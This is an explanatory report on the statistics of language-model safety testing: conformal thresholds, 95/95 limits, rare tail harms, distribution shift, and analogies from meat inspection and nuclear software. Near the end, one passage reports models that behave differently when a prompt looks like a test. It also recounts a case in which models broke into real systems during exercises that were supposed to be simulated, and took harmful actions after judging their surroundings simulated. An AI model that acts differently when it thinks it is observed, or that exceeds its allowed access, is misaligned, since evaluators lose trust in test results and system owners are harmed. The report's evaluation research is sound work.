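Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a known error rate on a score, even if no one knows what the score means. A developer scores a random set of fresh cases, sorts the scores, and takes the one at a rank chosen in advance as the threshold. The next case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the developer knows how likely it is to exceed the threshold. The method assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the results.

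Suppose a developer has a classifier that gives every conversation a risk score from 0 to 1, and wants to block high-scoring conversations without blocking more than 1% of harmless ones. The developer draws conversations at random from the traffic, and reviewers set aside the harmful ones, until they have 299 harmless conversations. The highest score among these is 0.82, so the filter will block every conversation that scores above 0.82.

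With a sample size of 299, we can be 95% confident that the filter blocks at most 1% of benign conversations. On average over repeated samples, it would block one in 300. Out of a million benign conversations a day, the 1% bound corresponds to 10,000 wrongly blocked, and the average is about 3,300.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many harmful conversations the filter catches. If one of the 299 conversations had been a toxicologist's question about lethal doses with a score of 0.99, the threshold would be 0.99 and the filter might catch almost nothing, but it would still meet the guarantee. The developer could reduce this dependence on a single conversation by setting the threshold at the fourth-highest of 773 scores. The confidence is the same, but the threshold tends to be lower, so the filter blocks more of the benign traffic it is allowed to block, 0.52% on average, and should also catch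 more harm.

Measuring the catch rate requires a second sample. If the developer draws 59 harmful conversations at random from a stated population and all of them score above 0.82, the developer can be 95% confident that the filter catches at least 95% of that population. If many of them score below 0.82, no threshold will satisfy both requirements, and the developer needs a better classifier.

### Calibrating a machine score to human judgement

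A classifier's score can also differ from people's judgments of what is harmful. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, set a threshold on a machine score so that harm as rated by people stays under a limit. They usually measure harm as the average over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst tenth.

The inputs are a random sample of prompts, a machine scorer trained on other data, and human ratings of the model's responses to the sampled prompts. Calibration goes as follows:

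1. Generate a set of candidate responses to each prompt. People and the machine both score all of them.
2. Pick a trial cut-off, and keep only the candidates with machine scores below it.
3. For each prompt, record the worst human rating among the candidates kept, or zero if none are left.
4. Sort these worst ratings across prompts, and estimate the tail average from them. With 6,000 prompts, the estimate for the worst tenth is the mean of the 600 highest ratings.
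5. Add a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound.
6. Repeat for other cut-offs, and choose the highest one for which this bound, and the bound at every lower cut-off, is within the limit.

The estimate in the fourth step is an L-statistic, a weighted sum of order statistics. Here the 600 highest ratings each get a weight of 1/600 and the rest get zero. Other weights would give the mean or a single quantile. The search over cut-offs works because raising the cut-off can only add candidates to each set, so the worst human rating, and therefore the risk, never falls. The developer can then stop at the last acceptable cut-off without correcting for having tried many.

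After calibration, the system generates responses to a new prompt until one has a machine score below the cut-off, then shows it to the user. Because calibration used the worst acceptable candidate, the limit holds whichever acceptable candidate the system picks. A strict limit takes more computation. If only one response in ten passes for some prompt, the system has to generate ten on average. The system can also decline to answer, which counts as zero harm, so a model that refuses everything would satisfy any limit.

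The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the tail average of human-rated harm is at or below the limit, no matter how poorly the machine scorer agrees with people. Chen and colleagues describe their guarantees as valid for finite samples, but their theorem for the L-statistic version holds only in the limit as the sample grows. Two other versions, built on the DKW and Berk–Jones bounds, hold at any sample size. The Berk–Jones version is probably the better choice for a developer who has a few hundred rated prompts and is interested in the worst few per cent.

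Chen and colleagues tested all three versions on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, with 40 responses to each from the model Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing, and set limits from 0.15 to 0.35 on the average toxicity of the worst half, quarter and tenth. All three kept the measured risk within the limit. The L-statistic version came closest to the limit and so needed the fewest generated responses. The number needed also fell as the rank correlation between the machine scores and the human ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.78.

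To save money, however, Chen and colleagues used Detoxify in place of human raters and a deliberately biased version of Detoxify as the machine scorer. The experiment is good evidence that the statistics work when the two scorers disagree, but it doesn't show how well the method works with real raters, who disagree with each other and overlook things.

### Conditions common to these guarantees

All of these methods need test cases drawn independently and at random from the population the claim is about. Zollo and colleagues call this requirement foundational, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may fail when the prompts change. Some corrections for shifted inputs exist, but they need data from the new population. The system, including its temperature setting, must also stay the same between testing and use. *Prompt Risk Control* works on a proprietary model that the developer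 can reach only through an interface, but not if the provider changes the model unannounced.

A risk bound covers a harm only if the scores measure that harm. A bound on Detoxify's toxicity score does not bound the risk of politely worded instructions for making a weapon. Human ratings help only if the raters can recognise the harm.

Evaluators must also fix the threshold, the rank and the list of candidates before they see the results, and they must calibrate on data that was not used to train the scorer. Evaluators control these conditions, so they are easier to meet than the requirement for representative prompts.

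Finally, each bound describes a population as a whole. A chatbot could meet a limit on the 92.5th percentile while giving all of its toxic responses to users of one language, if those users made up less than 7.5% of the traffic. A developer who wants the guarantee for every language has to sample each one separately or find a way to share evidence among them. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when a finite set of tests can certify a capability in several environments at once, and shows that the number of samples needed depends on a statistical measure of how far apart the environments are.

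## Harms that a passed test leaves possible

A model can pass a test and still cause serious harm, even with perfect sampling. Suppose the evaluator draws the test prompts at random from real traffic, every draw is independent, the judge never makes a mistake, and neither the model nor its users change afterwards. The 95/95 statement then holds, but the model can still produce harms that are too rare to turn up in the sample, and the statement puts no limit on how bad they are.

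### Which models pass

A model with failure rate p passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Failure rate | Passes 59 tests | Passes 299 tests | Passes 2,995 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | almost never | almost never |
| 1% | 55% | 5% | almost never |
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 97% | 74% |
| One in a million | 99.994% | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A model that fails on 1% of prompts meets the standard of a 95/95 test, but testing it on 59 prompts hardly distinguishes it from much safer models. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts is only 1.7 times as likely to get through all 59 without a failure.

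Pál and Makai illustrated this with an imaginary device that had 2,500 possible states, 25 of which (1%) violated a safety limit. They drew 100 samples of 59 states, and 55 of the samples contained no violation. They say it is false to conclude in those 55 cases that the system is safe. The 95/95 statement was still true every time, since 99% of the states were safe. The error is to shorten that statement to "safe". When they used samples of 458, their size for 99% content and 99% confidence, only one of the 100 samples missed every violation, but 73 missed the single worst state.

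Real models also have failures this rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five small open models on 313 openly harmful requests, with no tricks to get around their safety training. Each model gave one response per request, always choosing the most probable next token, and then 10,000 responses per request at a temperature of 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one response, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when it gave 10,000. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

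Some of this increase could come from mistakes by the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. But the same judge flagged at least one response to only 18% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%.

### Sixty slices of beef

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), had the same problem with a test of almost the same size. In 2007 it began testing beef trimmings, the offcuts that go into ground beef, for E. coli O157:H7, a bacterium that can kill. An inspector cut 60 thin slices from a production lot, typically 10,000 pounds or less, and a laboratory pooled and tested them.

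The USDA Office of Inspector General's *FSIS Sampling Protocol for Testing Beef Trim for E. coli O157:H7* (2011) criticised this plan. If 5% of a lot is contaminated, 60 slices will miss it 5% of the time. If 1% is contaminated, they will miss it 55% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching contamination of 1.5%, an inspector would need about 200 slices. (These figures assume that the bacteria are spread at random through the lot, which the auditors themselves say is not the case.)

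FSIS officials replied that they had not designed the plan to clear individual lots. They wanted to check that each plant's controls, such as carcass washes, were working, and to remind plant operators that the agency was monitoring them. The auditors thought 60 slices were too few for that as well.

The agency's defence has some merit, because repeated sampling is more likely to catch persistent contamination. If 1% of every lot at a plant were contaminated, four samples in a year would all miss it only 9% of the time. But FSIS took only about 3.5 samples per plant per year, so it would probably miss a week-long lapse.

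FSIS responded to the audit in *Risk-Based Sampling of Beef Manufacturing Trimmings for Escherichia coli (E. coli) O157:H7* (2012) and kept the 60 slices. It had not calculated a new sample size, "in order to stay resource neutral". It moved samples towards the kinds of plant and the months with the most positive results, and estimated that this would make a positive result about 2.5 times as likely. That is a sensible way to find more contamination with the same budget, but it doesn't make a clean result from any given lot more informative.

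Ten years later, FSIS's *Use of a Non-Destructive Surface Sampling Device* (2022) announced a plan to wipe the meat with a cloth instead of cutting slices. The agency wanted a faster and safer method that wasted less meat, and had found that the cloth picked up bacteria about as well.

The auditors observed that as plants get better at keeping carcasses clean, contamination becomes rarer and inspectors need larger samples to find it. Likewise, a test of 59 prompts that could expose a language model with a 5% failure rate would probably find no failures in a successor with a rate of 0.1%.

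### Later responses that exceed the tested maximum

An evaluator might hope that the highest score in the test will also be about the highest that users ever see. For any continuous distribution, there is an exact formula for the chance that it won't be. Let n be the number of tested responses and m the number of later ones, all drawn independently from the same population:

1. In a continuous population no two scores tie, so exactly one of the n + m scores is the highest.
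2. All the draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest.
3. At least one later score exceeds the tested maximum exactly when the highest of all n + m scores is among the m later ones.

The probability is therefore

m / (n + m)

For 59 tested responses, this gives:

| Later responses | Chance that at least one exceeds the tested maximum | Average number that do |
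|---|---|---|
| 59 | 50% | about 1 |
| 941 | 94.1% | about 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.994% | about 16,700 |

The last column is m/60 because each later response has a 1/60 chance of exceeding all 59 tested ones. The first row is Pál and Makai's finding that repeating the analysis gives a higher maximum half the time.

For a 95% chance that none of m later responses exceeds the maximum from n tests, n must be 19 times m. A million later responses would therefore require 19 million tests. No developer is likely to test a model 19 times as much as people will use it, so the tested maximum is a poor forecast of the worst response in use.

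Like the 1/60 chance, m/(n + m) is an average over all possible test samples. When scores can tie, it is an upper limit on the probability.

A later response can score above the tested maximum without being harmful. If the tested maximum is 31 and scores up to 50 are acceptable, a response that scores 32 is harmless. How many later responses score above 50 depends on the upper tail of the score distribution.

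### How bad the uncovered share can be

A 95/95 limit leaves up to 5% of the population uncovered, and no distribution-free method can determine how bad those responses might be. Suppose 95% of the responses from each of two models, C and D, have scores spread evenly from 0 to 30. Model C's other responses score between 30 and 35. Model D's scores are the same except for the top one in a thousand responses, which score between 95 and 100 instead of just under 35 and contain, for instance, working instructions for a weapon.

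The 95th percentile is 30 for both models, so any limit of 30 or more is correct for both. In 94% of tests with 59 prompts, none of Model D's extreme responses appears. The scores in those tests have exactly the same distribution as scores from Model C without its top one in a thousand, and no calculation on them can distinguish the models.

This example can be turned into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a formula takes 59 scores and returns an upper bound on the worst possible output that holds with 95% confidence for every distribution. For Model C, some number b is large enough that the formula returns less than b in at least 90% of tests. Now suppose the model is changed so that its top one in a thousand responses score above b. In 94% of tests, the sample contains none of those responses, so the change has no effect. The formula therefore still returns less than b in at least 84% of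 tests, and its bound is wrong in all of them, which contradicts the 95% confidence. The same argument works for larger samples, with a smaller share of responses changed.

On a scale that ends at 100, an evaluator can always use 100 as the bound. The bounds on the average of the worst tenth of responses rely on such a maximum. Harm measured in injuries or dollars has no known maximum, so even the average over the uncovered 5% could be arbitrarily large. An analyst can estimate that average by fitting a curve to the highest scores, but this requires assuming a shape for the tail.

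### The cost of certifying low rates

If the worst responses could be catastrophic, the evaluator has to show that they are extremely rare. For a failure rate of one in a million, 95% confidence takes 2,995,731 clean tests. A person who read one response a minute would need about 25 working years, so in practice the judge has to be a machine. If the evaluator wants to allow one failure, the number rises to about 4.7 million. (Sampling methods that deliberately make failures more common, and then correct for it, can need far fewer.)

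A failure rate of one in a million is still high for a popular product. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user sent one prompt a week, the prompts came from the tested population, and the failure rate were exactly one in a million, there would be 1,200 harmful responses a week. The true number could be higher, because many people send more than one prompt, or lower, because the real failure rate may be well below the upper bound. Whether 1,200 is tolerable depends on the severity of the harm, which could range from an insult to a recipe for nerve gas.

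The evaluator would need about 3.6 billion clean tests, equal to three weeks of that traffic, to lower the bound to an average of one harmful response a week. Even at that rate, 63% of weeks would have at least one harmful response.

### The argument over ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced similar numbers in the early 1990s, when aviation authorities required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought the requirement reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show by testing that software met the requirement.

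Their calculation is Bayesian. Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that the assessor started with no view about its failure rate. The probability that it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that the maximum from n tested responses holds for m later responses is n/(n + m). The chance that a program that has run for n hours without failing will run for another m hours has the same form. After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. An assessor must watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to say that it will more likely than not run for another billion.

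Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission. At that rate, testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli conceded that testing can work when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly. The average time to a failure is

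D = RKt / P

where R is the time per test, K the number of inputs per unit of time in use, t the length of the mission and P the allowed probability of failure. A system that received one input a month, and took a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days. They thought few real-time systems were like this.

A developer can send test prompts to many copies of a language model at once, which makes three million tests feasible. But K, the number of inputs users will send, is also enormous for a popular chatbot. Fast testing helps most when testers can run far more inputs than users will, which is hardly possible with a billion users.

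In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. With longer tests, doubts about the test equipment and about whatever decides if an output is correct matter more. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although other writers had supposed they did. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

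### Adding evidence about the design

The main reply to this argument is that assessors rarely start from ignorance. They may know how the developer built the system, what someone has proved about its design, or how similar systems have performed. *Assessing safety critical systems from operational testing*, by Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, develops this reply for self-driving cars. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor use prior knowledge with less risk of overstating it. In a simple version, the assessor states one prior belief and assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it.

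For example, an assessor might be 90% sure, before any testing, that a model's failure rate is at most one in ten million, and want to be 95% sure that it is at most one in a million. In the least favourable case, the rate has a 90% chance of being exactly one in ten million and a 10% chance of being just above one in a million. About 830,000 clean tests are then enough, instead of three million. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, it takes about 3.3 million, so the prior belief doesn't reduce the number of tests. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the rate is at most one in a million, no number of clean tests is guaranteed to raise that confidence, because the true rate could be just above the target.

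Prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if it is strong and supports a rate well below the target. Zhao and colleagues also find that it helps substantially when the design justifies high expectations of safety before road testing, but they accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that such evidence would be strong enough. If a developer's last ten products all met the standard, and the assessor had no other information, the next would meet it with probability 11/12, or about 92%. They also pointed out that engineers can't assume continuity in software, because a small change in input can completely change the output. Language models seem to have this problem too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of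 a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

Once failures are rare, evidence about a system's design may become more useful than further testing. The USDA Office of Inspector General expected that, if contamination kept falling, the Food Safety and Inspection Service might eventually gain more from examining how plants validated their controls than from testing more meat.

Another option is to require less of any one component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which no one could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A chatbot developer could add a filter. If the model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those responses, one prompt in a million leads to a harmful response that reaches the user.

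About 3,000 clean tests each of the model and the filter would be enough to show this only if the filter's tests used a random sample of the harmful responses that the model gives in use. Collecting 3,000 of those responses would take about three million prompts. The developer could write harmful test cases instead, but would then have to assume that the filter works equally well on the model's own harmful responses. Experiments with independently written programs give reason to doubt that assumption, because an input that one program gets wrong is often difficult for the others too.

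## Which prompts the bound covers

Every bound from order statistics covers only the input distribution that the evaluator sampled. If users send a different mix of prompts, the failure rate in use can be far above the bound, even if the evaluator made no mistake. Similarly, testing a filter on harmful cases that staff wrote shows only how well it handles staff-written cases.

### What the proof assumes about the draws

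The proof of the 95/95 rule assumes that the draws are independent and all come from one distribution. It first gives each draw a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, which is correct only if the draw comes from the population whose percentile the evaluator wants to bound. For prompts from another source, the chance could be 99% or 40%. The proof then multiplies the chances together to get 0.95⁵⁹, which requires independence.

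The next response has a 1/60 chance of exceeding all 59 tested ones if the 60 results are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The results don't have to be independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck, for example, are exchangeable but not independent, because the ace of spades can appear only once.

Exchangeability alone doesn't give the 95/95 guarantee. Suppose a provider assigns each new account to one of two models by coin toss. One model's harm scores are spread evenly from 0 to 30, and the other's from 50 to 80. An evaluator opens an account and tests 59 responses. The next response comes from the same model, so the 60 scores are exchangeable and the next one has a 1/60 chance of exceeding the other 59. But the 95th percentile across all accounts is 77, and an evaluator who gets the milder model will report a limit below 30. The limit is therefore too low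 about half the time, when the guarantee allows at most 5%.

Guarantees that rest on exchangeability hold on average. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that standard conformal methods control the error only on average over many possible calibration sets. The error rate with a particular calibration set can exceed the target without violating the guarantee, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains for a method that decides when a language model should decline to answer.

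### When a rare kind of prompt becomes common

Suppose 0.1% of test traffic is in a language that the model handles badly. The model responds harmfully to half of these prompts and never to any others, so its failure rate in testing is 0.05%. If an evaluator draws 59 prompts, the model has a 97% chance of passing on all of them, and there is a 94% chance that none are in that language.

The developer then launches the chatbot in a country where people speak the language, and these prompts grow to 10% of use. The failure rate is now 5%, a hundred times higher, although the model hasn't changed. Bigger tests would have produced stricter bounds, and the stricter the bound, the more it understates the new failure rate:

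| Tests | Chance that the model passes | Upper bound after a pass | Failure rate after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 97% | 4.95% | 5% |
| 299 | 86% | 1% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 22% | 0.1% | 5% |

All three bounds are correct for the old traffic. Running more tests makes the evaluator more likely to discover the problem, but even 2,995 tests would miss it more than one time in five. A product launch is also a fairly mild change compared with people choosing prompts to cause harm.

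### How far the failure rate can rise

If the evaluator knows something about how use differs from testing, two simple inequalities limit the damage. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in testing, Q(x) its probability in use, and h(x) its elicitation probability. (Earlier, Q stood for a quantile, and the elicitation probability was q(x).) The two failure rates are

p_test = Σ P(x) h(x) and p_use = Σ Q(x) h(x)

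Both formulas contain the same h(x), on the assumption that the model responds to each prompt the same way in testing and in use. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift.

Subtracting one rate from the other gives

p_use − p_test = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) h(x)

Prompts that are rarer in use than in testing contribute zero or less to this sum, so leaving them out can't make it smaller. For the remaining prompts, h(x) is at most 1. The difference is therefore at most the sum of all the increases in probability, which is the total variation distance, d, between P and Q:

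p_use ≤ p_test + d

In the language example, one class's share of prompts rises by 9.9 percentage points, so d is 9.9% if the mix within each class stays the same. The inequality allows a failure rate of up to 9.95%, but the actual rate is 5% because only half of the additional prompts lead to harm.

The other inequality multiplies instead of adding. Each term of p_use equals P(x) h(x) times the ratio Q(x)/P(x). If b is the largest value of this ratio for any prompt, then

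p_use ≤ b × p_test

Here b is 100, and 100 times 0.05% equals the true rate of 5% because all the failures are in the class that grew the most.

An evaluator doesn't know p_test and has to use an upper bound on it. After 59 clean tests, the additive bound on p_use is 14.9% and the multiplicative bound is 495%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. With about 6,000 clean tests, the bound on p_test falls to 0.05% and the multiplicative bound on p_use falls to 5%, whereas the additive bound stays above 9.9% however many tests the evaluator runs. But the ratio becomes infinite if users send any prompt that could never have come up in testing. If 1% of use is entirely new and the rest is unchanged, the additive bound rises by only one percentage point.

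Both inequalities also apply to the share of responses that score above a tolerance limit. With d at 9.9%, a limit that covers 95% of test traffic covers at least 85.1% of use. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* replaces d with the largest increase, at any threshold, in the share of cases that count as errors. This increase can be much smaller than d, because many changes in what people ask don't affect the score.

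Nearly every prompt longer than a few words is unique, so nobody can estimate P(x) and Q(x) prompt by prompt. An evaluator can instead compare the shares of broad categories, such as language or topic, and assume that the mix within each category is stable. This takes little work because nobody has to judge the responses, but the assumption could easily hide the prompts that matter.

### Correcting for a known difference

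With the ratios in hand, an evaluator can also turn old test results into a valid sample of current use. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, do this for image classifiers, with a guarantee that they identify as equivalent to the content and confidence of Wilks's tolerance limits. For a language model, the procedure would be:

1. Give each tested prompt the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).
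2. Keep each result with probability w(x)/b, and discard the rest.
3. Treat the results that remain as a random sample from Q, and apply the usual formula.

On average, one result in b survives, so an evaluator in the language example would need about 5,900 old results to end up with 59. About six of the 59 would be in the badly handled language, and about three of those would be failures, so the evaluator would see that the model no longer meets the standard. If the evaluator can run new tests, drawing 59 prompts from current traffic takes much less work.

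*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) keeps all the results instead of discarding so many, and multiplies each loss by its weight. A single failure can then count a hundred times, so large ratios still require large samples. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the weights to make the estimate more stable, but this introduces a bias that can make a safety test underestimate the failure rate. With a cap of 10, the weighted failure rate in the language example would average 0.5% instead of 5%.

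*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* corrects the number of samples directly. For a limit at the largest value, its formula reduces to

β = 1 − gⁿ

where g is the share of the *sampled* population that falls below the γ quantile of the target population. Without bias, g equals γ and this is the ordinary formula. Suppose the 95th percentile of harm in use is as high as the 99th percentile in testing. Then g is 0.99, and the evaluator needs 299 samples instead of 59. The 59-sample limit would have a confidence of only 45%.

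*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* uses the example of a Canadian dementia study that screened people at one point in time and followed those who had the disease. People who live with dementia for many years are more likely to be in such a sample, so it overstates typical survival. The paper simulated this kind of bias with 1,000 samples for each design, at a target of 95% confidence. The uncorrected formula usually gave too small a sample size, and the actual confidence was far below 95% in almost every case. With the more exact of two corrections, it was close to 95%. An evaluator who picks chatbot conversations that are open at a random moment would get too many long ones for the same reason.

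With the correction, the method is no longer distribution-free. The evaluator has to know how scores are distributed in both populations, or know the form of the bias and estimate the rest from a pilot sample. The form is simple for the open conversations, because a conversation's chance of selection is proportional to how long it lasts, but no such rule exists for most differences between test prompts and real prompts.

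Uncertainty about the weights reduces the confidence in the limit. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) covers the case where only the proportions of known classes change. If a limit would have 95% confidence with the true weights, and the evaluator has a range that contains those weights with 95% confidence, the combined guarantee is 90%. Park and colleagues also use a range for each weight, which they estimate by assuming that the two distributions are reasonably smooth. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that without such an assumption, a finite-sample guarantee of this kind is essentially uninformative, because the prediction set has to allow for almost any outcome. The corresponding limit on a harm score would be the top of the scale.

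### Building an operational profile

Software engineers who want to estimate a failure rate in use try to get the input distribution right before they start testing. They write down an operational profile, which lists the possible inputs and how likely each one is, and draw the test cases from it. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, did this for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. (Reactor analysts disagree about how to choose input distributions, but this study at least set its choices out in detail.)

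The system controls an experimental cooling loop at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. Part of its job is to send a shutdown signal when a fault in the loop threatens to speed up the nuclear reaction. Chu and colleagues tested it as follows:

1. They took the 200 most frequent combinations of component failures that would call for a shutdown from a risk assessment of the reactor. These made up about 99% of the expected frequency of such events.
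2. They drew 10,000 combinations at random, in proportion to their frequencies.
3. They filled in the details of each event at random, using 13 models of how components fail. A valve, for example, could take anywhere from 15 to 45 seconds to close.
4. A simulation calculated the temperatures, pressures and flows that would follow.
5. A computer fed these readings to a test copy of the control system, which ran the same software as the reactor, and recorded whether the shutdown signal came in time.

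In the risk assessment, the expected frequency of such events was about one a year, so the tests represented about 10,000 years of operation. Chu and colleagues counted no failures. Starting from a uniform prior, they estimated a mean failure probability of one in 10,000, which matches the system's reliability goal, and a 95% upper bound of three in 10,000. But with the same prior, the probability that the system meets the goal is only 63%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

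Chu and colleagues had to decide what counted as a failure. The first full run produced 27 late signals, 964 early ones and one apparent failure to send any signal. They couldn't reproduce that failure in 100 attempts and blamed the test equipment. After they recalibrated it, a second run of all 10,000 tests produced 45 late signals and 16 early ones, which they attributed to small inaccuracies in the hardware that converts the readings. If the 45 late signals were counted as failures, the estimate would be 46 times higher.

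The result also depends on how accurate the profile is. The three most frequent combinations, all of which cut off cooling to the loop's heat exchanger, account for 86% of the events. The simulation didn't include the equipment on the far side of the heat exchanger, so Chu and colleagues represented all of these faults by reducing the rate of heat transfer. They also assumed that the reactor was at full power and that details such as valve closing times were uniformly distributed. They acknowledge that the effect of such simplifications is hard to quantify. The 10,000 tests, though strong evidence about the simulated events, are therefore weaker evidence about real ones.

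A chatbot developer's task is easier in one way, because an existing product's logs already contain millions of real inputs. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation that uses more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. These tasks are closer to an operational profile than invented problems would be, but they may differ from customers' tasks. Developers also can't tell from the old product's logs what people will ask of a more capable one.

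### Benchmarks are not samples of use

Most published safety results come from benchmarks, whose makers choose or write the items, as with AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts. If a model passes all 520, the 0.57% bound would apply to a population of prompts that the same people might have written in the same way. The inequalities above give no useful bound for ordinary use, because hardly anything that users type is on the list, so d is close to 100% and the largest ratio is infinite.

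A mismatch between the test prompts and the prompts users send can make a model look worse or better than it is in use. A benchmark of openly harmful requests probably overstates how often ordinary users get a harmful response, but it omits innocent-looking prompts that lead to one.

Benchmarks are still useful for comparing models on the same items. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular selected real systems and grouped them by predicted difficulty, so the 38% success rate does not estimate the share of the world's systems that GPT-6 Astra could break into.

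### A new version is a new population

Even with identical prompts, a new model has different elicitation probabilities, and results for the old model don't bound them, however many there are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If the runs were independent, its success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

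AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled and says the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. The version an evaluator tests therefore includes both the model and any filters and settings around it.

Settings that look minor can matter a lot. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the quantization (the numerical precision of the stored model). They tested eight small models with a method that returns a set of possible answers to a multiple-choice question, calibrated to include the right one 90% of the time. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, the rate averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. On other models and benchmarks, the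 effect was sometimes mild, and sometimes the sets became larger than necessary. A developer therefore can't assume that a change of settings is harmless, or correct for it with a standard allowance.

Rewriting the instructions around a question can also push the risk above the intended limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a threshold meant to keep the risk of a wrong answer below 10%. The risk was 7.8% with a more formal prompt template, but 20.3% with one that asked the model to reason first. Recalibrating on examples with the reasoning template lowered the risk to 6.7%.

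Retesting after each change is the simplest remedy. If a developer expects to switch between settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately under each one and using the largest threshold. The same approach works for tolerance limits. The highest limit holds with at least 95% confidence for whichever setting is in use, provided that the choice of setting doesn't depend on the test results. Their 12 combinations of settings would require 708 samples.

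### When a test looks like a test

A model may also act differently when its prompt contains signs of a test, such as an obviously fictional company. Test prompts with these signs and real prompts without them come from populations that don't overlap. A model that causes harm 10% of the time without the signs but never with them will pass any number of these tests.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its models had broken into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Its pre-release testing had not anticipated these cases. When Anthropic recreated one of them in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the company is cautious about what this implies for real surroundings. It considers building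 evaluations that represent a model's behavior in deployment an open research problem. These findings don't measure how often models act differently in tests. Tests could overstate harmful behavior as well as understate it, since a model might take risks in an apparent simulation that it would avoid elsewhere.

Comparing the wording or topics of test and real prompts without looking at the responses won't reveal such a difference. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes more generally that some changes can't be detected in unlabelled data and need a labelled audit. For a chatbot, an evaluator could draw 59 prompts with their responses at random from each week's live traffic and have a judge score them. The sample would come from real users, the current version and the current settings, with no signs of a test. Any harm would already have happened by the time the responses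 were scored, and the resulting limit would apply to the week already past.

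## Dependent samples, repeated tests and scoring errors

Fifty-nine recorded passes can be weaker evidence than they appear, even if every prompt comes from the right population. The responses may resemble one another, the evaluator may have left other test runs out of the report, or the judge may have missed some of the harm.

### Ten prompts with six responses each

An evaluator who sends one prompt 59 times without getting a harmful response can be 95% confident that this prompt's elicitation probability is at most 4.95%, but learns almost nothing about other prompts.

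Suppose instead that the evaluator draws 10 prompts at random and collects six responses to each, or 60 in all. Survey statisticians estimate what such a sample is worth with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the results of two responses to the same prompt. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. If responses to a prompt always agree, ρ is 1, the design effect is 6, and the 60 responses count as 10. If there are no failures among them, the bound on p rises from 5% to 26%.

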